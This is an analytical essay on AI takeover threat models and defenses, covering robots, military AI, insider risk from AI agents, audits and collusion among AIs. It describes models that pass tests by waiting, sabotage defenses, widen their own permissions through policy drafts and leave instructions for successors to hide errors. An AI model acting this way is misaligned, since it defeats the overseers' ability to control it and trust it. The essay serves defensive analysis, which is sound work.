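An AI that wanted to remove humans and survive would first need machines to repair turbines, mine copper and operate chip factories, because its chips need constant electricity and eventually wear out. An AI that didn't care about surviving could act without these machines, but it wouldn't stay in control for long.

Replacing human workers with robots would be an enormous step. The International Energy Agency estimates that energy alone employs around 70 million people. An AI could do without most of them, since it would not need to heat homes, but it would need chips, and a single machine for printing the most advanced chips has more than 100,000 parts. Robots in the necessary numbers would show up in sales figures, electricity use and satellite photographs, so people would have a chance to react while the AI still needed them.

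The robots may not alarm anyone who sees them, though. Companies would buy robots to maintain data centers once the robots cost less than technicians, and a misaligned AI's factory would look much like any other. In *AI 2027*, both governments see the robots being produced and are glad to have them.

The AI might also need fewer robots than it would take to run a whole economy. After a collapse, it could salvage spare chips from warehouses and use solar panels that last 25 years or more. A few thousand capable robots might keep a small AI running while they built more robots. But they would have to restart chip production before the salvaged chips failed, and robots built from scrap would probably be less precise than the ones that built them. An AI that could safely wait would have little reason to take these risks.

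A stronger objection is that the AI could keep people working for it. Most employees already follow instructions from computer systems. A police officer who stops a driver and sees an arrest warrant on the screen makes the arrest without asking who entered it. An AI with money could pay wages, and one that controlled a government could force people to work. Workers could still strike or cut the power if they understood what was happening, and replacing them with robots would remove that risk. An AI would therefore need robots to do without human workers, but it could take over without robots, so a shortage of them does not prove that we are safe.

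### How many machines there are

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, up 11 percent, and 59 percent of those went to China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. Most of these machines do one job in one place. According to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock hits 5 million milestone*, 59 percent of new robots handle materials or tend other machines, and 16 percent weld or solder.

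Humanoid robots could in principle do a wider range of human jobs, but there are far fewer of them. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) puts global shipments in the first half of 2026 at 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports more than 22,000, from Counterpoint Research. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cites nearly 25,000, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) mentions a Chinese industry group's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Part of the confusion is over whether a robot with a human torso and wheels counts as a humanoid.

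Analysts also disagree about what the robots do. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (El Diario Web, 2026) cites Counterpoint figures showing that about a third work in entertainment, 27 percent produce research and training data, and fewer than 18 percent work in manufacturing or logistics. WAM's source puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, perhaps because "commercial" can include jobs such as greeting visitors at a trade fair.

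In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Counterpoint expects a little over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, about three times the 2025 total. If shipments kept tripling every year, they would reach a million a month, or 12 million a year, in 2031. WAM's source expects about 60,000 in 2026 and half a million in 2030. That is growth of about 70 percent a year, which would reach 12 million a year around 2036. An AI that managed the factories might speed this up a great deal, so the present numbers are reassuring for a few years at most.

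Drones are much more numerous. Ukraine's defense ministry bought more than 1.5 million small first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Drones would add to an AI's force, but they can't do work such as repairing a turbine, so the AI would still depend on people.

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many of these machines an AI could command from a distance. Many older factory robots take instructions from a controller in the same building. Ukrainian pilots typically steer first-person-view drones from some kilometers away, by radio or through a thin fiber-optic cable, so there is no central server from which an AI could seize them all. Humanoid robots look more exposed, because Agibot and Unitree shipped about three quarters of them, and Unitree offers updates over the internet. In 2025 security researchers described a flaw in several Unitree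 models that let an attacker take full control of a robot via Bluetooth and let one infected robot infect others nearby.

### Where armies use AI

The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted a strategy in January that requires its leading AI projects to report progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was probably not thinking of AI takeover, but it is one of the risks of imperfect alignment.

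Some military uses of AI are clerical. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial in handling classified material, and Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) reports that guidance on writing military software with AI took effect in September. These uses still carry risk, because classification determines which officials see a document, and a flaw in military software could later let an attacker in.

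AI also helps commanders choose targets. In June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to turn intelligence into options for commanders more quickly. It is also reorganizing how it manages drones. Hegseth put a single manager in charge of unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). He then proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and a memo two months later set deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

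NATO's partnership with OpenAI is narrower. The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* reports that the alliance will use OpenAI's Daybreak tools to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs. OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. Buterin wants more of this kind of cyber-defense. Nothing in the announcement puts OpenAI's models in charge of weapons, but the work does give them detailed information about the alliance's weak points.

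### What keeps a person in the decision

US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

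The policy may loosen. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the doctrine, a human initiates actions today. It describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That reply describes the present, so it is compatible with the doctrine's description of future systems.

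In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets that memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn toward caution after AI companies had a relatively free hand.

AI companies impose some limits of their own. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government then labeled the company a "supply chain risk", according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. OpenAI did reach a deal, and the contract language in its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) forbids using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human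 control. OpenAI says this refers to the policies in force when it signed, so the limit would still apply if the department later relaxed its policy.

OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud and won't install them on weapons, which would need an onboard model to work without a connection. Supplying a model through the cloud makes it easier to withdraw, provided OpenAI still controls it. Several months later, in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI supported legislation on autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, saying that companies shouldn't settle such questions alone. That seems right, since a contract binds only one supplier and an army can look for another.

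The commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. But the person deciding may have only minutes and must rely on what the warning systems show. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An AI that controlled the display could make a false alarm more convincing by showing hundreds.

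### How an AI could capture weapons

Breaking in would often be the hardest method. Armies encrypt their command links and keep important networks off the internet, and hardened software would help protect them. Still, a single weak point can expose a lot of equipment. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers got into the management network of the satellite company Viasat and used its ordinary commands to disable tens of thousands of modems, some of which served Ukraine's military. Nearly 6,000 German wind turbines also lost their remote monitoring, but they kept running because each had its own local controls.

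Enemy jamming gives armies a reason to put more of the decision-making on the drone. A drone that needs no radio link is harder to hijack in flight but also harder for its owners to recall, so the army loses some of its ability to stop a drone with a misaligned model on board.

An army could buy such a model and install it itself, without any break-in. A coup needs enough soldiers to obey, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on their own parliament, but ten thousand drones running the same model would probably all make the same choice.

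Tests before purchase would find many ordinary faults. If a drone passes 3,000 independent trials without a dangerous failure, its owners can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below

3 / 3,000 = 0.1 percent

The result doesn't cover conditions that the trials left out. A model that behaves well until it receives a particular signal would pass all 3,000, and so would one that recognizes a test and waits. Thorough testing also takes time. Hegseth has put test and evaluation on a list of barriers that his department will treat as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than reliability. A faster schedule leaves less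 room for the slow and unusual trials that might expose a model that is waiting to misbehave, even if the testing is careful.

Advising officers may be the easiest way for an AI to misuse military force, because it never has to control a weapon. It can shape the intelligence and options that officers use when they give orders. Requiring a human to approve each strike protects people only if that human has time and independent information. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target by a system called Lavender. Israel's military denied using AI to identify terrorists. If the report is accurate, the approvals were close to a formality, and an AI trying to start a war could have added false targets with little risk of detection.

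### What d/acc offers

The fourth domain of d/acc, large-scale physical defense, would help people endure an attack. A town with solar panels, batteries and its own communications could keep its water pumps running and stay in contact with neighboring towns after an AI had cut the national grid. The AI would then have less power to extort obedience. But this equipment wouldn't stop a drone, and the AI would also have a use for the solar panels.

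In his reply to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin also says local authorities should run physical security, including anti-drone defense. He thinks it is fairly clear how to defend against the scenario's mosquito-sized killer drones, as with mirror life. He may be right about larger drones, which defenders can catch with nets, jam or hit with their own drones. But jamming fails against drones that are controlled through a cable or fly themselves, and nobody has shown how to protect a city from thousands of insect-sized weapons.

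An AI could also overwhelm local defenses one at a time, even if they outnumber its forces in total. Suppose 100 towns have 200 interceptors each, and an AI has 5,000 drones. The towns have four times as many interceptors as the AI has drones. But if the AI sends 1,000 drones against one town and every interceptor there destroys a drone, 800 still get through. The AI can then move on to the next town. Towns that shared their interceptors would do better, but this requires central coordination, which gives the AI a more valuable target to capture. Independent local defenses would still take time to defeat, and they could turn a planned surprise attack into a long and visible war.

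Buterin mentions open-source robots only briefly, in a passage he calls science fiction. In it, people who have moved their minds into a commercial robot could keep a backup in an open-source one of a different brand. Avoiding dependence on one manufacturer is sensible now, because two companies hold much of the humanoid market. Open designs would also let outsiders look for back doors. But an owner who installs the same AI model in robots of both brands is no safer from that model.

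Buterin considers "military-adjacent actors" the primary source of risk, and expects them to push hard for exemptions from any treaty on advanced AI hardware. He says they must not get these exemptions, because progress would then continue only in military projects, which might increase the danger. He also worries that political pressure will tie a leading AI closely to military applications and make many alignment methods less likely to work. In his 2025 essay, he adds that safety rules by default exempt a government's own military and the companies that work closely with it.

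The evidence supports Buterin's point about military exemptions from AI regulation. The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. His claim that armies are the most likely source of catastrophe is more speculative. A company's internal research model could also escape control, and *AI 2027* begins with such a model. But an army can give a misaligned AI weapons, secrecy and legal protection at once, and d/acc has no technology that deals with this. Buterin points out that secure hardware for defense could also help verify a treaty, which would at least make it harder to cheat.

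### Switches, separate links and slower updates

Some useful measures already exist in other equipment. Factory robots have emergency stop buttons that cut power to the motors. Many nuclear weapons have locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from arming them without a code. A drone could have a similar lock, built as a circuit between its computer and its weapon, so that no software on board could arm the weapon alone.

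The code could also expire, like the weekly signatures in Buterin's hardware pause. If people stopped issuing codes, a captured fleet would lose the use of its weapons within days without anyone having to reach it. This would work only if the codes came from people and machines that the AI didn't control, and a fast attack could be over before the last codes expired.

A stop command should travel over a separate link, with its own radio and a simple receiver that the main computer can't reprogram. Then an AI that captured the ordinary command network would also have to capture a second, different system. Two links that pass through the same satellite company would give much less protection than they appear to.

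Limits on remote updates address the risk that one bad update reaches every machine. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty file. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. If an army updated 5 percent of a fleet of 10,000 drones each week and discovered any fault within two weeks, at most about 1,000 drones would have the faulty update. But a misaligned model that behaved well for a year would still reach the whole fleet, because the rollout would take only 20 weeks.

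| Measure | If an AI breaks in | If the army installs a misaligned model | If AI advice shapes the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical cut-offs and expiring codes | Strong, if people notice in time | Strong, if people notice in time | Weak, because people want the weapons to fire |
| Separate stop link | Strong, unless the AI captures both links | Fairly strong | Weak |
| Limits on remote updates | Limits how many machines it captures at once | Helps only if the fault appears early | None |
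| Tests before purchase | Find some security flaws | Find ordinary faults, may miss a patient model | Weak, unless testers also examine the advice |

Every entry in the last column is poor. An off switch protects people from a machine that disobeys, so it wouldn't help if a general were deceived, because his drones would be following his orders. Measures that aren't devices would help more, such as intelligence from independent sources, slower decisions and officers who can refuse orders.

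### The cost of holding back

Armies still have a serious argument for using AI. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that existing defense plans can't keep the United States safe by themselves, because engineers designed the equipment for a world that changed more slowly. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, and a rival with capable AI might find a way around American defenses in much less time. They think China's AI companies already work closely with its army. They want American laboratories to use the best models to look for weaknesses in American defenses first.

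The argument is strong for defensive research and for the software repairs that NATO wants, and fairly strong for some weapons, since a drone that stops working when jammed is little use against an enemy whose drones keep flying. A country that refused all military AI might also lose a war to one that used it, in which case its caution would not have protected anyone.

Generous and colleagues also warn that a rogue AI could become a new kind of enemy, able to deceive its overseers and perhaps impossible to deter. A country that adopts AI to avoid losing to a rival may therefore be arming a rogue AI, and so may its rival. They suggest keeping varied weapons that don't share the same weaknesses, so that it would be harder for one AI to disable or capture them all, but they admit this could set off an arms race.

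Cut-offs and staged updates also have military drawbacks. An enemy could try to steal the codes or jam the stop link, and weapons that switch off without word from headquarters give an enemy a reason to strike the headquarters first. Staged updates leave most of a fleet with an old flaw for weeks. Commanders will probably accept these drawbacks more readily for systems they can do without for a while, such as stored drones and planning software, than for missile defenses that must fire within seconds. If rivals agreed to fit the same cut-offs, the disadvantage would be smaller, but each side would need a way to check the other's weapons without learning how to switch them off.

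## What does perimeter defense do when the AI already works inside?

Perimeter defense keeps outsiders out and assumes that whatever is inside is trustworthy. It does very little about a misaligned AI that already works for the organization, because the AI has the access that the perimeter is meant to deny outsiders. The rules that banks and spy agencies use against dishonest employees would help more. They could probably contain one misaligned model in an organization where people still check the work, but they would do far less about a workforce of models that shared a flaw and mostly checked one another.

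### An intruder and an insider at the same company

A regional electricity company might rely on one AI model to write updates for the software that runs its substations and to draft its policy on who may use which systems. The model would also have its own account and a valid key so that it could test and install the updates.

A hacker would have to get into an office computer, move through the network and reach the controls. A company that deploys a model inside its systems gives it this access from the start. Memory-safe code doesn't stop the model, because it doesn't need to exploit a memory error. The barrier between the office network and the controls lets software updates through, including the model's. Alarms that flag unfamiliar logins are unlikely to catch the model, because it logs in thousands of times a day as part of its normal work. Formal verification would still help if someone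 other than the model wrote the specification.

The model could also gain power through the policies it drafts. Suppose one lets maintenance accounts skip a second approval in an emergency. Managers may well sign it because it sounds sensible. They would then have formally given the model wider powers, and an investigator would find no break-in.

Human insiders have shown how well an attack from inside can work. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than a year sending useful improvements to XZ Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include, before its overworked maintainer granted them the right to publish releases. In February 2024, an official release with a genuine signature contained a back door. An engineer, Andres Freund, discovered it later that year only because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long.

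There is at least one small sign of an AI model working against its developer from within. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unwanted behavior from users. This account is secondhand and omits how often it happened, and hiding errors is much less serious than seeking power. Still, Agent-4 in the scenario *AI 2027* also achieves its goals mainly by shaping its successor.

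### How much of the work AI already does

AI companies seem to have given their models more inside work than anyone else has. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By August, Claude was "leading" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). Google says AI writes 75 percent of its new code. At OpenAI, about 70 percent of researchers use four or more agents, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη*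 (2026).

All of these companies are measuring themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. When articles in 2025 claimed that AI was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code, an outside researcher argued in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that this probably wasn't true. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, concludes that the public evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. Lines of code also tend to overstate productivity. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

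Elsewhere the shares were lower when last measured. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that estimated AI wrote about 29 percent of new Python functions from American programmers on GitHub.

Governments publish even less, and none seems to report how much of its policy a model drafted. The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier, but a "use" could be anything from a chatbot that answers questions about annual leave to a tool that reads benefit claims. About 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. Anthropic found in 2025 that people in Washington, DC, used Claude 3.82 times as much as expected from the city's population, but this is weak evidence about government because many lawyers and lobbyists also work there.

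A model can write most of the code without being in control. Engineers at Anthropic still choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). But they can't read eight times as much code in the same working day. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint.

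Anthropic has Claude review every proposed code change before it is made. Looking back, the company found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is good evidence that Claude can catch honest mistakes, but not that one copy of a misaligned model would report another.

Machines also do most of the supervising of agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterward and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts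 a week. People therefore see about one transcript in every one to two million through this process. That may be fine, because most transcripts are presumably routine, but it makes safety depend on the automated filters.

### Who would build the defenses?

In the late 1980s the FBI asked one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, to help find out who had betrayed two of its Soviet sources. Hanssen had betrayed them himself, and the FBI didn't arrest him until 2001. Part of the July 2025 discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* was about whether AIs asked to build defenses against AI would be in Hanssen's position.

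Daniel Kokotajlo applied Abram Demski's argument about sabotaged defenses to one of Buterin's more futuristic ideas, a wearable device that would print medicines and inject them as soon as the wearer caught anything. He wrote that if every superintelligence is misaligned, only those AIs will be developing these devices, and they will sabotage the devices where it suits their plans. The argument shows that the AIs would have the opportunity for sabotage, so Buterin can't treat defenses built by an AI as if a neutral party had supplied them. It doesn't show that the AIs could weaken those defenses without anyone noticing.

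To catch an AI that withholds ideas, Tom Davidson proposed comparing its list of promising defensive projects with one from human experts. He thought that training the AI not to hold back ideas might also remove its misalignment. The comparison works for omissions if the experts know enough to think of the missing idea themselves. It is much less useful when the AI lists an idea but then carries it out badly. A poor air filter would fail a laboratory test, but a flaw in a monitoring system might not show up until the AI exploited it.

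The training could also backfire. In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that punishing a model for bad behavior might teach it to misbehave only where nobody will catch it, rather than to behave well. He thought it unclear which would happen.

Kokotajlo answered Davidson with an analogy to OpenAI. He wrote that if the company's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power, they would be spending money on better ways to govern it and lobbying to make those methods compulsory for everyone. In his view they aren't, but few people treat this as proof of bad intent, because there is no agreement on what a reasonable company would do. If a misaligned AI neglected the defenses that mattered, that would also look like a matter of ordinary priorities.

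He is right that a gap alone doesn't show its cause. By Mint's account, in one week of July 2026, safety work got about 6 percent of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the AI-driven part. Those percentages don't show whether the most important safety project got any of it. But the analogy has a weakness, because a company can assign its model to a neglected project right away, while the public can't give OpenAI orders.

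Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, made a similar objection. He wrote that a few nonprofits pressing OpenAI would achieve little, but the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society would have a substantial effect. He thought a company's power over its own AI was closer to the second case, so if everyone at OpenBrain supported Davidson's test, it should make a real difference. Kokotajlo replied, "OK, fair." He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and worried about competitors, terrorists and China, while a few junior employees were suspicious.

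After that concession, the two sides mostly disagree about whether the overseers would be united. Oversight can work if they are, and Kokotajlo predicts that they won't be. His prediction is plausible, since the AI under suspicion would also be advising them. A company could improve its chances by having the experts write their list first and by deciding, before it suspects a model, which omissions would be serious enough for it to stop using that model. The committee in *AI 2027* had to work out what its evidence meant while a rival was two months behind.

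### Rules for dishonest employees

Banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear forces have long assumed that some of their people will be disloyal. Their precautions are useful here because they apply to everyone and don't depend on identifying the traitor first.

**Least privilege** means each account gets only the permissions its current job requires. At the electricity company, the model could work on a copy of the control software without access to a real substation, and its permissions could expire when it finished a task. Of all these precautions, this one probably gives the most protection for the effort, because it limits the damage even if nobody suspects the model.

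Restricting an agent's access also conflicts with the reason companies want agents. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude found the cause in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. A company that refuses such access gives up that speed whenever something breaks. If it grants access in an emergency, it needs to make someone responsible for revoking it afterward.

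Two-person approval became more common at the National Security Agency after Edward Snowden, a contractor with a system administrator's access, took classified documents in 2013. A second reviewer adds much less if both tend to miss the same flaws, as two copies of the same model would. Two people who both read the model's own summary of its work are only somewhat better than two copies. No company has enough careful reviewers to assign two to every change, so it would have to save them for the most dangerous ones, such as changes to permissions, monitoring or the training of the next model.

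**Separation of duties** keeps one employee from controlling a whole process. The clerk who requests a payment can't also approve it. Similarly, a model that writes software shouldn't write the specification, the tests or the rules for its own access. The electricity company broke this rule when it let the model draft the access policy.

Anthropic does not let a newly trained model that advances the frontier work on future models for its first 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A longer wait gives people more time to study the model, but a model that behaves well only until the wait ends could do so for 90 days about as easily as for 14.

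But the rule exempts safety work, presumably because Anthropic wants its best model on its hardest safety problems. That is a fair reason, but the exemption lets a new model start immediately on the work where sabotage could do the most harm. Amodei himself writes, in a statement reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, that companies should be cautious about using AI for alignment research because they may not be able to trust what it produces.

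Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). On its own, this is a perimeter measure. It keeps a model away from outsiders who might misuse it but doesn't limit what the model does for Anthropic's own staff. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that the company's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use.

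**Independent audits** are done by people whose pay doesn't depend on the result. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks from automating AI research and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR wasn't claiming that the danger was high, and thezvi wrote in October that METR had questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

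The Geek reports that six specialists from Apollo Research will soon begin a more intrusive audit at OpenAI, spending four months looking for signs of sabotage by its models. They will see some of the source code and training data, test results and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons and black out some of the evidence in Apollo's two reports, but it isn't allowed to remove a conclusion for being unflattering.

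Six people can't read very much of what 30,000 agents would write, but random checks still have some force. Suppose a model sabotages one change in every 100, and the auditors study 500 changes chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is bad is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

If the model sabotages only one change in 10,000, the chance drops to about 5 percent. Auditing can therefore keep sabotage rare, even if auditors sometimes miss a bad change they review. That would protect a bank very well against theft, but it is less comforting if a single change to a monitoring system would be enough to enable a takeover.

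Government auditors are in a worse position than private ones. The federal center that assesses AI models has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Auditors also increasingly need AI to do their work. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they had to use AI to analyze it, according to InfoCom.

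### Would a second supplier help?

An organization can at least avoid using a model to check itself. It could buy the model that writes its code from one developer and the model that reviews that code from another. Naam would like the whole AI community to use "each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". This approach fits well with d/acc, since it needs several strong developers and no central authority.

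Demski's doubts about similar training methods and data apply here. He adds that one model has already been known to act like another because the other's output got into its training data. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can remove much of the benefit of a backup. Suppose each of two models has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, the chance that both are misaligned is 1 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that something they share, such as training data, makes both misaligned, and the rest of each model's risk is independent, the chance that both are misaligned is a little over 5 percent. Adding a second supplier then roughly halves the risk that no aligned model is checking, instead of cutting it to a tenth.

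Halving the risk is still worth paying for. A company could estimate how much the models' blind spots overlap by planting flaws in its own code and checking whether both models miss the same ones. This test would not reveal whether the models had agreed to ignore flaws they noticed.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Finnveden worries that even AIs with entirely separate histories might all end up misaligned, and that they could then cooperate to overthrow people and divide the spoils. Davidson asks why they wouldn't make a deal with people instead. One AI could inform on the rest, and people could reward it through courts and contracts they intend to keep respecting. AIs that plan to seize power by lying and breaking the law have less reason to trust one another's promises.

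Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replies that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful. Finnveden favors offering deals but doubts that people would offer enough to an AI that wanted a lot. He also expects that once AIs passed some level of ability, people couldn't judge which of two AIs accusing each other was telling the truth. Davidson thinks some evidence would remain easy to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy its own weights out of the company.

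Davidson's argument is stronger for models whose work people can still check. A court or a board could use a log file showing an attempted escape as evidence, and an informer would only have to point to the file. For an AI far beyond human ability, Finnveden's doubts are hard to answer. A second supplier is therefore likely to be most useful in the next few years, and any reward for informing would have to be in place before the AIs had anything to report.

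### When most of the workforce is AI

The usual rules assume that most insiders are honest. If one bank clerk is crooked, managers, auditors and the police can still catch him. Christiano's talk describes a world in which AI systems do much of that work too. They also run factories and data centers, write most code, make most trades and handle complicated lawsuits. Few people understand the details, so developers increasingly train AIs on whether the results look good. Other AIs detect and correct most of the bad behavior, because events move too fast for people to follow.

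Christiano doesn't think this is necessarily a disaster, and his optimistic futures look much the same. In them, if one system misbehaves, the others stop it or alert people. The danger is that developers might train all the most capable systems in similar ways and give them the same flaw. His account doesn't require a single mastermind, which makes it quite different from *AI 2027*.

He compares the result to a revolt or a coup, which can succeed or fail depending on what the participants expect of one another. Suppose there are 100 systems and a takeover needs 60 of them. A system that expects the others to stay loyal has nothing to gain by rebelling, since they will shut it down. If it expects at least 59 others to join, it gains by rebelling. The systems and their records up to that day could be identical in both cases. Years of good behavior would then be weak evidence about what they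 would do once their expectations changed.

Christiano suggests several things that might change them. A war could distract people and make strange events harder to notice. A few systems might start misbehaving, and others might take this as a sign that people were losing control. The systems could also tell one another that the time had come. The peaceful situation is less stable when a takeover needs fewer systems.

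He called this speculative, gave it a probability in the tens of percent, and expected that laboratories would see clear experimental evidence first if the problem was real. He also thought in 2023 that people would probably be all right if every deep-learning system turned against them at once. That is less certain in 2026, because companies now use agents in much more of their work.

One response is to keep some essential work in human hands, which increases the number of systems a takeover would need. Ukrainian crews could restore power by hand in 2015 because their substations still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Competition discourages keeping people in these roles, since they usually work more slowly without AI. According to InfoCom, a September 2026 paper by senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, among others, warns that people who withdraw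 from AI research may lose both the chance to notice problems and the skill to fix them. The electricity company's staff could lose their skills in the same way. Running a substation without the model one day a month might prevent this, though it would cost money and inconvenience staff.

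## How does the coverage look once routes are weighted by likelihood?

Nobody appears to have published a probability for each of the six routes to takeover, so any overall estimate of how much d/acc would help depends on guesses. D/acc would remove about a quarter of the risk under one plausible set of guesses, and about a sixth under another that gives more weight to AI already working inside institutions. Both figures are probably too high if the AI can switch routes when it meets a defense.

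### What people have estimated

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 0.38 percent. These are estimates of the total risk, and neither group had to specify what means the AI would use.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), split the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and multiplied their probabilities:

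0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The first four numbers concern whether people will build and deploy capable AI systems that seek power against their wishes. The fifth, 0.40, is the chance that this power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost control, and the sixth is the chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. All six routes to takeover fall under the fifth number. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but he didn't break the fifth number down by route.

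In an August 2020 survey, 75 researchers from organizations working on AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and gave probabilities for five scenarios and an "other" category. The scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, many AIs that seek influence and then seize power, AIs that pursue easily measured targets instead of what people want, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. The median probabilities were 10 to 12.5 percent for each scenario and 20 percent for "other".

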